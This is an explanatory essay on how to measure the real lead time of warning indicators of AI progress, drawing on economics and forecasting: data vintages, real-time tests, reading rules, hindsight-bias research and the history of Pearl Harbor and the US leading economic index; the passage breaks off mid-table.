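# How Early Could AI Warning Signs Be Read? Reconstructing What Was Known at Each Date

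## The dates that matter in measuring an indicator's lead time

An indicator of AI progress is a number used to judge how capable AI systems are and how fast they are improving. One indicator is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers often keep it secret, so outsiders estimate it and revise their estimates when new details come out. Another is the score on a benchmark, a set of test problems. Scores change after publication when somebody finds errors in the answer key, discovers that the problems were in a model's training data, or reruns the test with a better setup. Composite indices, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI, put many benchmark scores on one scale, and adding new scores can change the values of models released long before.

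An indicator's lead time is the interval between the date on which a reader could have read its warning and the date of the event it was meant to warn of. Lead time is easy to overstate, because most people measure it with today's data, which nobody had at the time. Economists ran into this problem decades ago, so much of the vocabulary below comes from economics. *A Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists* (Croushore and Stark, 1999) cites the best-known case, an American index of leading indicators that predicted output much worse with the figures available at the time than with the revised ones.

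### An invented example

Suppose a monthly index of AI capability comes out two months late, so January's figure appears in March. Its publishers have announced that a value above 100 counts as a warning, and that they will raise the alarm once the two newest months in a release are both above 100. In September they replace a faulty source and recalculate the whole year's figures. The event the index is meant to warn of happens in December.

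| Release | Newest month in it | Value in that release | Value in today's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | January | 97 | 101 |
| April | February | 97 | 102 |
| May | March | 98 | 102 |
| June | April | 98 | 103 |
| July | May | 98 | 103 |
| August | June | 99 | 103 |
| September | July | 104 | 104 |

A reader who followed the index's releases had three months' warning, because no published value was above 100 until September, when the release put July at 104 and revised June to 103. Anybody who downloads the index today sees it pass 100 in January and concludes that it gave eleven months' warning.

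The eleven-month lead time conflates several dates. Capability rose in January. The keepers collected January's results in, say, February, and published a figure for January in March. The alarm rule first fired on published figures in September, and the event followed in December. *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* (Ahmed, 2026) draws the most important distinction, between the period a figure describes and the date it became available. An estimate of January's employment can have one value in February, another in March and a quite different one after the annual revision, but a forecaster in February had only the first.

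An event can also have two dates, when it began and when it was announced. *Real-time Prediction of the Great Recession and the Covid-19 Recession* (2023) gives the example of the American recession that began in January 2008. The National Bureau of Economic Research, which dates American recessions, did not announce its start until December 2008. Lead time is measured to the date of the event, so a signal in June 2008 would have come five months late, even though it preceded the announcement by six months. The announcement date still matters because a statistical model re-estimated every month during 2008 would have been fitted to data that wrongly counted the recession months as normal. One remedy in the paper is to stop updating the model's coefficients once the bureau announces the start of a recession and to resume only when it announces the end, which it did in September 2010.

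### From apparent to real lead time

A vintage is a dataset exactly as it stood on a given date, without later revisions. Croushore and Stark compiled one for each quarter from November 1965 onward, each holding what an economist could have had in hand on the 15th day of the quarter's middle month. They write X(t, s) for the value of a variable in period t according to vintage s. The latest data are simply the newest vintage, here called L. Three dates are then enough to define both kinds of lead time:

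- A is the first period t for which X(t, L) is above the threshold.
- R is the first date s on which the reading rule, the rule that says when the indicator counts as having given a signal, fires on vintage s. This is the readable date.
- E is the date of the event.

Apparent lead time = E − A

Real lead time = E − R

In the example, E − A is eleven months and E − R is three, so eight months of lead time are lost between A and R. The remedy depends on the cause. Faster publication recovers time lost to late release, and better first estimates recover time lost to inaccurate early figures.

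Separating the effect of data revisions from that of later observations takes an intermediate test. Orphanides and van Norden (1999) describe one in *The Reliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time*, though for a different purpose. They were studying the output gap, the difference between what an economy produces and what it could produce at full potential. Their "Final" series uses the full history in the last data vintage they had, from early 1999. For the "RealTime" series, they estimated the gap separately on each vintage and kept the first available estimate for every quarter. For the "QuasiReal" series, they cut the 1999 vintage off at the first quarter of 1966, estimated the gap for that quarter, then repeated the process, adding one quarter at a time until the end. The RealTime and QuasiReal estimates for any quarter use data covering the same period, so any difference between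 them comes from data revisions.

Applied to warnings, the first procedure gives a real-time test, which uses for each past date only the vintage available then. The second gives a quasi-real-time test, which removes later observations but leaves later revisions in. Let P be the date on which the figure for period A first came out, and Q the date on which the rule would have fired if every release had already contained today's values. Then

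R − A = (P − A) + (Q − P) + (R − Q)

The first bracket is the publication lag of two months, from January to March. The second is the detection delay of one month, from March to April, because even with perfect figures the keepers would have had to wait for a second month above 100. The third is revision, which took five months, from April to September.

Detection delay is short here because the rule is simple. A rule that looks for a bend in a trend needs many more observations after the bend, and estimates at the end of a series are the least settled. The revision term can be negative. If first estimates tend to be too high, the rule fires earlier on the vintages than on today's data, and the real lead is longer than a quasi-real-time test suggests.

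A quasi-real-time test of the imaginary index would report a lead of eight months, from April to December. This is more accurate than eleven months but still five months too long. The reference work *Forecasting* (2020) calls this kind of analysis "pseudo real time" and warns that it may exaggerate how well a forecast would have done. The test gives eight months only if the data are cut by publication date. Cutting by the period described would let January's figure into a test for January, which removes the publication lag as well.

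Economic data are routinely revised by enough to matter. Croushore and Stark compared vintages of American consumption growth from 1986, 1993 and 1998, and found that the annualised rate for some quarters had changed by nearly 5 percentage points. Changes of more than 2 points were not uncommon. Some of these revisions came from a new method rather than the correction of errors. In 1996 the statisticians changed how they weighted prices, which altered growth rates from the 1950s. The past values of a composite AI index can likewise change whenever its makers alter the formula.

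The archive limits how precisely anyone can date R. With one snapshot a quarter, a signal that first appeared a week after a snapshot shows up almost three months late. Ahmed also warns that the earliest value in an archive may not be the first one published, since a series may have entered the archive after many revisions. In that case, the archive gives only the latest possible readable date.

The date an indicator was invented also matters, because nobody could have read it earlier. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), several researchers pointed to the growing length of tasks that AI can complete as evidence of progress. They often cited the evaluation nonprofit METR, which had formalised its measure of task length only about five months before the interviews. METR's chart includes much older models, but nobody could have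 seen those data points when the models came out.

### Fixing the reading rule and counting false alarms

A test that uses the right vintages can still mislead if its rule was chosen after the event. Suppose an analyst who knows about the December event looks through the imaginary index's original releases and settles on a threshold of 97.5. In the June release, both March and April stood at 98, so the rule now gives a warning in June. The real lead doubles to six months, but only because the analyst knew about the event when choosing the threshold. The analyst could have moved the threshold in the same way for any event that followed a slight rise, so the rule has to be set before the test begins.

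A usable rule names the series, the threshold, how long the signal must last and how soon the event must follow. *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, 1998) describes an early model, a warning system that treats an indicator passing its threshold as a signal that a crisis may come within 24 months. Without a time limit, an alarm would count as correct however late the crisis came.

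Another example is the Sahm rule for recessions. In *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator*, Claudia Sahm defines the signal as a rise in the three-month average of the US unemployment rate to at least 0.50 percentage points above its lowest three-month average of the previous 12 months. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis publishes a version computed from the unemployment rates available in each month alongside the ordinary *Sahm Rule Recession Indicator*, so anyone can compare the two. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger*, the rule fired by the fourth month of all nine recessions since 1960. It also fired in November 1976, when there was no recession then or soon afterwards. But Sahm only proposed the rule in 2019, when she already knew the dates of nearly all these recessions.

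AI policy documents sometimes propose a trigger without a rule for deciding when it has been met. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report mostly drafted by language models and checked by RAND researchers, calls for concrete triggers tied to observable indicators. One of its examples is the point at which AI systems have substantially automated more than 50 percent of AI research. This example sets a threshold but does not specify who measures the percentage or from what data, so two careful readers could date the crossing years apart.

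The most explicit AI case so far concerns research topics. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted topics in 80,814 papers from five large AI conferences between 2017 and 2025. Their rule flags a topic that is new within the last three years, has grown at least 2.5-fold in one of the two latest yearly intervals, has appeared at three or more of the five conferences, and has between 5 and 300 papers a year. They set the thresholds on data up to 2021, applied the rule to the 223 topics with at least ten papers in 2022, and checked which of those at least tripled their 2022 count in some year from 2023 to 2025. The rule had flagged 19 of the 30 topics that tripled, but also 52 that did not. About 27 percent of the flagged topics therefore tripled, compared with 13.5 percent of all 223.

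Whether a record like that is any use depends on what mistakes cost. Alessi and Detken (2011), in *Quasi real time early warning indicators for costly asset price boom/bust cycles*, ranked financial indicators for 18 countries with a loss function that takes in policymakers' relative dislike of missed crises and false alarms. In its simplest form:

Loss = θ × (share of events missed) + (1 − θ) × (share of non-events that set off an alarm)

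Here θ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on missed events. Khanbayov and Kurban's rule missed 11 of 30 surges and gave false alarms for 52 of the 193 topics that did not surge. At θ = 0.5, the rule's loss is about 0.32, compared with 0.5 for ignoring it and missing every surge. For a reader who minds false alarms much more, at θ = 0.2, the rule's loss is 0.29, compared with 0.2 for ignoring it, so ignoring it is better.

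Even this test was not fully blind. Its designers drew the criteria from five earlier surges, including large language models, which took off after 2022, and 3D Gaussian splatting, a way of rendering scenes that they say emerged only in 2024. They also labelled the whole collection afterwards with a single method, so the test is quasi-real-time at best.

False alarms should be counted using the same vintages as the hits. Suppose two releases of the invented index in an earlier year stood at 101, and the keepers later revised both months down to 96. Readers at the time saw an alarm and nothing happened, but the alarm no longer appears in today's data. An analyst who takes the September signal from the vintages and the false alarms from the latest data will miss it and make the index look more reliable than it was for those readers.

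### Who could read it

The date on which an indicator became readable depends on who was reading it. Staff at the imaginary index's own office had January's raw results in February. With AI, the gap between insiders and everyone else can be wide, because a laboratory can test a model for months before releasing it. An outside evaluator with early access finds out next, and the public last. The same event therefore has several lead times, and a claim that something was "knowable" is incomplete without specifying who could have known it.

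*Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published results on the mathematics behind two encryption standards, which it had obtained with unreleased Claude models. Its staff knew earlier. Before publication, researchers claimed to have seen the findings and employees posted vague hints on social media, according to The Information's *Why Anthropic's Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts*. Someone following those posts might have suspected a result but could not have checked it. The findings therefore became readable to the public on 30 November, and the earlier hints were at most a different and weaker kind of signal.

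This gap may grow. Two researchers in the interview study said one milestone to watch for is AI companies deciding to keep their models internal to gain a research advantage. Public benchmark scores would then cover released models but not the best ones. Sarma and colleagues think laboratories are best placed to track how far AI is automating AI research, and that outsiders working from indirect signs would be far less reliable. If so, the extent of that automation, which is the most important indicator for sudden gains, is also the one the public can read last.

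Information can sit in a laboratory's files before it is published, and then go unnoticed for weeks. People who do notice it may not believe it. The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018), a review of research on how people respond to warnings, reports that there is almost always a delay between an alert and protective action. Whatever the hazard and whoever sends the warning, people first try to understand the message, decide whether they believe it and whether it concerns them, and look to others for confirmation. If readers of the September release took until October to notice the figure and until November to accept it, they had one of the three months left to act.

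Those last two delays occur on the audience's side, and real lead time as defined here excludes them. They still bear on the common complaint after a disaster that officials ignored the warnings. King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded* (2019) describes research by Christoph Meyer, who began by asking whether such accounts exaggerate how good the warnings were and underestimate how hard it was to know whom to believe. A readable date settles only part of that dispute, because it can show that a signal was available by September but not how many other equally public and alarming signals were competing with it that month.

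## 1962–1975: Pearl Harbor and the first experiments on hindsight

After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, the Navy removed the fleet's commander, Admiral Husband Kimmel. A congressional committee later compiled 39 volumes of evidence, much of it highly critical of the people responsible for the base's security, as the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff recounts in *Hindsight* (1974). The historian Roberta Wohlstetter studied this material for *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). She concluded that there had been plenty of warnings, but that they were easy to pick out only after the attack. She borrowed the word "signal" from communications engineering for evidence that points to a particular danger, and "noise" for the mass of evidence that is irrelevant or points elsewhere.

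One of her cases is the "bomb plot" message. In late September 1941 Tokyo told its consul in Honolulu to divide the waters of Pearl Harbor into five areas and report which ships lay in each. Today this looks like a plan for bombers, but officers who read the translation in Washington that October thought Tokyo wanted shorter reports or was just being thorough. Japanese diplomats were also gathering information on American forces in Panama, in Manila and on the West Coast, according to *Pearl Harbor Revisited* (Parker, 2013), a National Security Agency history.

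In another case, American radio listeners lost track of Japan's aircraft carriers in late November. They had lost track of the carriers several times earlier that year, when the ships were in home waters, and Kimmel's staff supposed that the ships were there again. Parker adds that on 26 November the listening station in the Philippines wrongly reported that all the carriers of Japan's two main fleets were still in home waters.

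Bayes' rule shows how much the noise matters:

Odds after the signal = odds before × P(signal if this is the target) ÷ P(signal if it is not)

Suppose an officer thinks there is a 5 percent chance that Pearl Harbor is the target. Suppose also that Tokyo would request detailed ship reports from 90 percent of the ports it planned to attack and 80 percent of those it did not. The message requesting these reports from Pearl Harbor would then raise the officer's estimate only to 5.6 percent. If Tokyo requested them from just 1 percent of the ports it did not plan to attack, the same message would raise the estimate to 83 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why nobody can judge the message without knowing how many similar ones Tokyo sent about other places.

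The Navy had not read some of the most telling evidence before Pearl Harbor. Between early September and 4 December 1941, American stations intercepted 26,581 Japanese naval messages, but the Navy had too few codebreakers to read them as they came in. When analysts decrypted the surviving messages in 1945 and 1946, they found orders for carriers to practise firing torpedoes at anchored warships. Parker argues that the Navy might have avoided the disaster if it had assigned its codebreakers to this traffic instead of diplomatic cables. That may be right, but the proof that the naval messages were more valuable comes from reading them years later.

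### Fischhoff's experiments

In his doctoral research, Fischhoff found a way to measure what Wohlstetter had observed. In *Hindsight bias*, a later account of the work, he writes that her book strongly influenced his research. The main paper is *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 1975, reprinted 2003).

Fischhoff gave students at two Israeli universities descriptions, about 150 words long, of events they were unlikely to know. The events were the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967, and two cases of psychotherapy. Each description came with four possible outcomes. Fischhoff randomly assigned the students to five groups, one of which was not told the outcome. The other four groups each read an extra sentence presenting a different outcome as the true one, so three of them received a false outcome. All the students then estimated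 how probable each outcome had been, given the description, with the four figures adding up to 100 percent.

The average answers of the English-speaking students on the Gurkha war, with 20 people in each group, were:

| Outcome | Probability from students who heard no outcome | Probability from students who heard that this outcome occurred |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
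| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The six versions of the experiment produced 24 such comparisons, and in all 24 the students who believed the outcome had occurred gave it a higher probability. The difference averaged 10.8 percentage points and ranged from 3.6 to 23.4. Hearing that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds students gave it, and the effect was largest for outcomes that had seemed unlikely. Only 2.1 percent of the students who had heard an outcome treated it as inevitable by giving it a probability of 100 percent.

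The students also rated the relevance of each fact in the description on a seven-point scale. Hebrew-speaking students gave the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" an average rating of 4.28 when they were told no outcome, 5.78 when told that the British had won and 4.11 when told that the Gurkhas had won. Readers who know the ending judge the evidence differently, as well as the result. Fischhoff connects this with Wohlstetter's remark that a signal is "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings" before the event.

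A second experiment tested whether people can set their knowledge aside. Eighty students read descriptions that included an ending, and Fischhoff told them to answer as if they did not know what had happened. Their estimates for the reported outcomes were still 9.2 points higher on average than those of students who had not been told, which was not significantly different from the 10.8 points in the first experiment. In a third experiment, 94 students guessed how students elsewhere, who had not heard the result, had answered. Guesses for the reported outcome were 8.7 points higher among those who had been given an ending than among those who had not.

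The last of these tasks most resembles writing the history of a warning, because the historian knows the outcome and tries to work out what someone who didn't know it would have thought. The experiments suggest that trying to ignore the outcome does not help much.

### Misremembered forecasts

People also misjudge what they themselves predicted. Fischhoff and Beyth studied this in *I Knew It Would Happen* (1974, published as a journal article in 1975), using President Nixon's 1972 visits to Peking and Moscow. Before each trip, Israeli students gave probabilities for 15 possible outcomes, including Nixon meeting Mao at least once and the United States and the Soviet Union agreeing on a joint space programme. Between two weeks and several months after the trip, the researchers unexpectedly asked the students to fill in the questionnaire again with the same figures. If they could not remember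 a figure, they were to give the one they would have given at the time. The students then marked which events they thought had happened.

For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. The share was 67 percent after two weeks and 84 percent after three to six months. For events they believed had not happened, only 57 percent mostly made the expected error of remembering lower probabilities than they had given. According to the lines Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the typical answers, students remembered a forecast of 30 percent as about 65 percent if they thought the event had happened, and as about 26 percent if they thought it had not.

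Students later thought that 10 percent of the events they had originally given no chance had happened. But in the forecasts they remembered making, hardly any event below 30 percent had happened. This mistake can also lead people to miss the next warning. Someone who gave an event a 30 percent chance but remembers giving it 50 may decide to act next time at 50 percent, and will then be unprepared for another event that looks as likely as the last one did.

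The study had 119 participants. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence drew on it when advising analysts, and observed that analysts rarely appear, or let themselves appear, very surprised by the events they follow.

### The size of the effect

Later research found that the effect is usually small. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) pooled 122 studies and found an average correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and judging it more likely. It calculated that at most 7 to 27 percent of people might decide differently because of the effect, depending on how familiar the task was and what they learned about the outcome.

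*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) covers 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations. This is close to the earlier correlation of 0.17, which corresponds to about 0.35 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.39 means that a randomly chosen person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than one who doesn't about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The effect was larger for general-knowledge questions than for real events and case histories, which are more relevant here.

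Attempts to replicate Fischhoff's own experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, repeated the second experiment with 890 people. One of the failures, a 2025 study by Seda and colleagues that fixed its methods in advance, suggests that the original result is hard to reproduce. The general effect has far more evidence behind it than these experiments, but 10.8 points is not suitable as a standard correction.

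It is also hard to train people out of the bias. The usual advice is to explain how some other result could have come about. Slovic and Fischhoff reported in 1977 that this reduced the effect without removing it. However, Guilbault and colleagues found that the effect was no smaller overall in studies that tried to reduce the bias. Their comparison combines many techniques, so one of them may still work. Consulting a written forecast is more reliable, because the forecaster doesn't have to remember or reconstruct the figure.

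### When it is rational to adjust

Psychologists generally treat hindsight bias as a mistake. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, say that it "thwarts sound appraisal" of past events as people experienced them. The philosopher Brian Hedden disagrees. In *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, he defines the bias as being more confident that somebody's evidence supported a hypothesis once you know that the hypothesis is true. Let H be the hypothesis and S the degree to which the other person's evidence supported it. Someone shows hindsight bias if, for some threshold t,

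P(S > t, given H) > P(S > t)

Hedden gives two reasons why this can be rational. First, outsiders rarely have all the evidence that the people involved had. A railway employee, for instance, has years of observations that no jury will hear. Second, evidence points towards the truth more often than away from it, so a derailment is some reason to think that the employee had seen signs of danger.

His other reason applies even to someone who has all the evidence, because it can be hard to tell what the evidence supports. In his example, a person analyses data on a chemical and a rare cancer but has forgotten part of a formula. One version of the formula gives an exposed person a risk of 0.999, and the other gives 0.001. If both versions seem equally likely to be right, the expected risk is about 0.5. If an exposed person then gets the cancer, the first version becomes 99.9 percent likely by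 Bayes' rule, and the expected risk rises to about 0.998. This large shift is correct even though the data on the chemical have not changed.

Fischhoff and Beyth had anticipated part of this. They describe an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls. Somebody draws two of each and then another blue one, returning each ball after drawing it. The chance of blue was 50 percent before the fifth draw, and it is right to raise that estimate afterwards. If every mix was equally likely at the start, the new figure is 4/7, or 57 percent. The legal scholar Maggie Wittlin makes the related point in *Hindsight Evidence* that, at trial, a bad outcome can be evidence of a bad decision.

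A blog post, *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias*, extends the argument to a person's own past opinions. On this view, people who trust their own judgment but are unsure what they thought should conclude, after an event happens, that they had probably expected it more than they had supposed. A commenter replied that later events cannot change the probability someone assigned at an earlier date.

People can be uncertain about fixed facts, so the adjustment may still be reasonable despite the reply. But the reply does provide a way to check whether people have adjusted too much. Reasonable guesses about forgotten forecasts would sometimes be too high and sometimes too low, and over all the events that happened they would average the original figures. Most students in the Nixon study erred upward, which seems to be more than reasonable adjustment. Hedden calls his defence partial and accepts that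 people can adjust too far or adjust to protect their self-esteem.

The objection to dating a warning is strongest where records are missing, because the outcome is then a clue to what people may have seen. With a complete vintage, meaning the full record as it stood at the time, that clue isn't needed. The outcome can still help in choosing a better rule for reading the signs next time, but it cannot change the date on which the old rule was triggered.

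### How retrospective histories misdate warnings

A historian who looks back from an event for its earliest sign will nearly always find one. Suppose an archive holds 200 messages that have nothing to do with the event, and each has a 2 percent chance of seeming to foretell it. The chance that at least one will seem to do so is 98 percent. Choosing the earliest message that seems to fit then gives the longest possible lead time.

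The same historian tends to leave out the signals that proved wrong. Without them, no one can count the false alarms or calculate the denominator in Bayes' rule. Some of the omitted signals may have been correct warnings of a different attack. In late November 1941, American intelligence saw Japanese forces gathering for operations in the south, and the weight of evidence pointed to the Philippines, which Japan did attack. That evidence drew attention away from Pearl Harbor.

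Historians can also write as if someone at the time had all the messages and knew which to trust. Washington did not normally share decoded diplomatic cables with commanders elsewhere, and Parker thinks it is clear that none went directly to Kimmel after July 1941. A few officials in Washington could therefore read the "bomb plot" message before the attack, but Kimmel could not.

The date on a document can mislead as well. On 6 December the Japanese consul in Honolulu cabled that there was "considerable opportunity left for a surprise attack", in a message mostly about barrage balloons. According to UNC Libraries, which reproduce the cable, the Navy intercepted it that day but did not translate it until 8 December. An archive sorted by interception date would place the cable a day before the attack, even though it became readable only a day after. Historians of AI scaling can make the same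 mistakes if they single out the early papers whose predictions came true.

Records from before the outcome can correct all of these errors if they include the messages that proved irrelevant as well as the famous ones. With them, a historian can count the competing signals, see who received each one and when, and apply the same rule to every signal. Fischhoff recommended looking for transcripts of what had reached Kimmel by 7 a.m. on the day of the attack. He also advised forecasters to write down their predictions and their reasons, as the contestants who forecast AI scores on the MATH benchmark later did with their probabilities.

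Where no such record exists, Fischhoff suggested giving the case to people who do not know how it ended. In his example, a prison warden gave a murderer an overnight pass and the man absconded. To judge the warden's decision, Fischhoff would have disguised the file, sent it to other wardens and asked whether they would have issued the pass.

Testimony given after the event is a poor substitute for records made at the time. In January 1942 Commander Joseph Rochefort, who had led the Navy's codebreakers in Hawaii, told an official inquiry that Japan's foreign office had always collected useless information and that his unit's records contained hundreds of messages that were "just trash". His testimony, reproduced in Station HYPO's *Foot Notes* (2018), supports Wohlstetter's account of the noise. But after the attack Rochefort had reason to play down what his unit had held. When asked about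 one intercept, he said there was no record of it.

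## 1991–2001: A leading economic index tested on the data of its day

Economic statistics are better documented than wartime intelligence because governments publish them every month and libraries keep the old issues. In 1991 the economists Francis Diebold and Glenn Rudebusch published two studies of the American index of leading indicators. They found that the index forecast much worse with the figures available at the time than with revised figures.

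The US Commerce Department published this composite index from 1968 until late 1995, when the Conference Board, a private business research group, took it over.

### Components and weights

The index combines monthly statistics that tend to turn before the whole economy does. *Real-Time Tests of the Leading Economic Index* (McGuckin and Ozyildirim, 2003) describes a version with ten components, including the average working week, new claims for unemployment insurance, orders for investment goods, housing permits, stock prices, consumer expectations, the money supply adjusted for inflation, and the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. Most of these have an obvious reason to move early. For instance, builders need permits before they can build, and employers often cut hours before they cut jobs.

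Zarnowitz's (1992) main argument for combining economic series, in *Composite Indexes of Leading, Coincident, and Lagging Indicators*, is that recessions have different causes, so a series that fell before one recession may not fall before the next. He adds that errors in separate series partly cancel out, and that a combined index is much smoother than its components.

The monthly change in the index is a weighted sum:

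Change in index = w₁ × (change in component 1) + w₂ × (change in component 2) + …

Each component's weight is inversely proportional to the typical size of its monthly changes, which stops the most volatile series from dominating. If stock prices typically move by 3 percent a month and the working week by 0.3 percent, the working week gets ten times the weight. A 0.3 percent fall in hours then lowers the index as much as a 3 percent fall in stock prices.

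The choice of components helps explain why the index seemed to foretell recessions so well. Researchers scored candidate series on six criteria. In the 1967 version of the system, 20 percent of the score depended on how consistently a series had led past turning points, and another 20 percent on how regularly it had tracked past expansions and recessions. An index made from the highest-scoring series was therefore likely to turn down before the recessions its designers already knew about. The final Commerce Department edition, from November 1995, falls before every recession since 1948.

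The designers knew that the first figures were unreliable. Zarnowitz reproduces scores from 1984, on a scale from 0 to 100, in which the leading index got 100 for smoothness and 0 for revisions. Some components arrived too late for the first release, and the department did not estimate them, so the index usually changed a good deal a month later. In 1989 the department dropped two of the late series to reduce these revisions.

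### The recession of 1973

*Forecasting with Real-Time Macroeconomic Data* (Croushore, 2005) shows how much difference the date of the data can make. A recession began in November 1973. In the leading economic index as it stood in December 1989, the figures for 1973 and 1974 give a clear warning of it. In the September 1974 edition, the figures for the same months rise steadily with a few interruptions, and no earlier edition suggested a recession either. Ten months into the recession, readers of the index still had no signal of it.

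The Commerce Department then rebuilt the index. Croushore thinks the new method explains more of the improvement than corrections to the underlying data do. The 1973–75 review added the inflation-adjusted money supply, among other changes. Prices were rising quickly in 1974, and fast inflation can reduce the money supply's purchasing power even as the number of dollars grows. The new component was a reasonable choice, but nobody could have seen its signal in the index before the revision.

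### Warnings before 1991

Economists had known for decades that revisions could mislead them. Croushore and Stark trace research on the problem to Arnold Zellner's 1958 analysis of provisional estimates of national output, Oskar Morgenstern's *On the Accuracy of Economic Observations* (1963) and a 1969 study by Rosanne Cole.

Cole measured how much preliminary data worsened forecasts, using American data from 1953 to 1963. Simple projections from preliminary figures had typical errors about 1.55 times as large as those from revised figures. In a model of consumer spending, preliminary data doubled the forecast error.

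She also traced the extra error to its sources by making three forecasts. The first used preliminary data throughout, the second put revised data into the model fitted to preliminary data, and the third used revised data throughout. Comparing the first two shows the direct effect of inaccurate figures, and comparing the last two shows how much those figures had distorted the model's coefficients.

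### Diebold and Rudebusch's test

In most tests of the leading index before 1991, researchers either fitted an equation to the whole history and checked how closely it matched, or fitted it to the early years and used it to forecast the later ones. The second approach is called a quasi-real-time test because it still used revised index values, and some of the components had been chosen using the outcomes being forecast.

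Diebold and Rudebusch (1991), in *Forecasting Output with the Composite Leading Index*, used the provisional and partly revised values available in each month. Their first vintage, from December 1968, covers January 1959 to October 1968. Each later vintage adds a month and includes whatever revisions had come out by then. Their data for a companion study, *Turning point prediction with the composite leading index* (1991), contain more than 70,000 entries and include every preliminary, revised and final estimate since the index began.

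They used the index to forecast industrial production, the output of factories, mines and utilities. Production is partly predictable from its own recent past, so the index had to improve on that to be useful. The comparison was between two equations:

Without the index: production = a + (past values of production) + error

With the index: production = a + (past values of production) + (past values of the index) + error

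For each month, Diebold and Rudebusch fitted the equations, which give each past value its own coefficient, to the data then available and made a forecast. They then repeated the process with the next month's data. Adding the index improved forecasts on revised data, but its performance deteriorated substantially on the data available at the time, and adding it no longer helped. Croushore summarizes the two studies by saying that the index "does not lead and it does not indicate".

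McGuckin and Ozyildirim later used the same vintages and extended them to 2002, which gives a sense of the size of the effect. Instead of industrial production, they forecast a broader index of current conditions that also covers employment, income and sales. They tried 36 equations with different time spans and numbers of past values. The average squared errors, multiplied by 100,000, were:

| Period forecast | Without the leading index | With the index as published | With the revised index |
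|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–1988 | 10.935 | 10.106 | 6.884 |
| 1989–2002 | 3.723 | 3.342 | 2.968 |

For 1968–1988, the revised index reduced the error by 37 percent and the published one by less than 8 percent, so a test on revised data would have made the index look nearly five times as useful as it had been. The gap was smaller after 1988, when the reductions were 20 and 10 percent.

### Revised figures or better-chosen components?

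The index can improve in hindsight for two reasons. Statisticians replace early estimates of the components with more complete ones, so the January figure for housing permits may change by June. The people who maintain the index also change its weights and components, which Diebold and Rudebusch write they did to improve how well the index led the economy. Better early estimates could reduce the first problem but not the second, because a component's value as a warning sign may only become clear after the recession.

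Diebold and Rudebusch suspected that changes to the index's list of components were an important cause of its poor real-time record. McGuckin and Ozyildirim disagree, arguing that most changes had practical reasons, such as an agency discontinuing a series or a better one becoming available. Both worked for the Conference Board, which publishes the index, but they also tested the effect of the changes directly. They calculated the index for 1989 to 2002 from the component figures available at each date, once with the 1989 list and once with the list introduced in 1996.

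The 1996 list did slightly worse than the old one on revised data for the years just before 1996, when hindsight should have helped it most, so hindsight doesn't seem to explain its success. For 1989–1996, the revised index reduced forecast errors by 27 percent with the old list and 21 percent with the new one. On the figures available at the time, the reductions were almost equal, at 16 and 17 percent. Over the whole period to 2002, the new list reduced real-time errors by 12 percent, while the old one increased them by 2 percent. The 1996 change therefore seems to have made the index more useful to people reading it at the time.

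That result has little bearing on the overhaul after the 1973 recession, which is the best evidence for Diebold and Rudebusch's suspicion. The larger gap between published and revised performance before 1989 would fit their explanation, since the list of components changed several times in those years. It would also fit larger data revisions, because the index still included the components whose data arrived late. McGuckin and Ozyildirim acknowledge that the 1996 list removed two false signals from the historical record.

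Studies disagree about whether the index works at all mostly because they use different forecasting equations. McGuckin and Ozyildirim reproduced the negative result with equations like those of Diebold and Rudebusch, which used monthly levels and month-to-month changes. Their own equations used growth over periods of up to nine months, which smooths out some of the noise.

Heij, van Dijk and Groenen (2009) also concluded that the index helps to forecast growth in industrial production in real time. The published version, *Real‐time macroeconomic forecasting with leading indicators* (2011), reports this for forecasts one to six months ahead between 1989 and 2009. It also criticises a common way of testing the index, which combines the index's original values with final figures for past production. This gives the competing forecast an unfair advantage, because the final figures contain corrections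 that no forecaster had at the time. McGuckin and Ozyildirim acknowledge the same weakness in their own test. A real-time test has to use the right vintage of every input, including the inputs to the competing forecast.

### A table with a column for every vintage

For years, anyone who wanted to run such a test had to compile the old data again. Dean Croushore and Tom Stark, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, began building a shared collection in 1991. Other economists kept proposing models that seemed to beat the bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters, but they had tested them on revised data, which the survey's respondents did not have when they made their forecasts.

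The work took most of a decade. Old publications often printed revised figures without a release date, and Croushore and Stark sometimes had to work out whether a number had come out in the second week of February or the third. They included only figures they knew were available by each cut-off date. Students typed in most of the numbers. To catch mistakes, the team checked that the components of output added up to the total and plotted growth rates to spot implausible jumps.

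The resulting table has a row for each period described and a column for each vintage. This is part of the one for real output, meaning output adjusted for inflation, in billions of dollars:

| Quarter described | Nov 1965 vintage | Feb 1966 vintage | May 1966 vintage | Nov 2003 vintage | Feb 2004 vintage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
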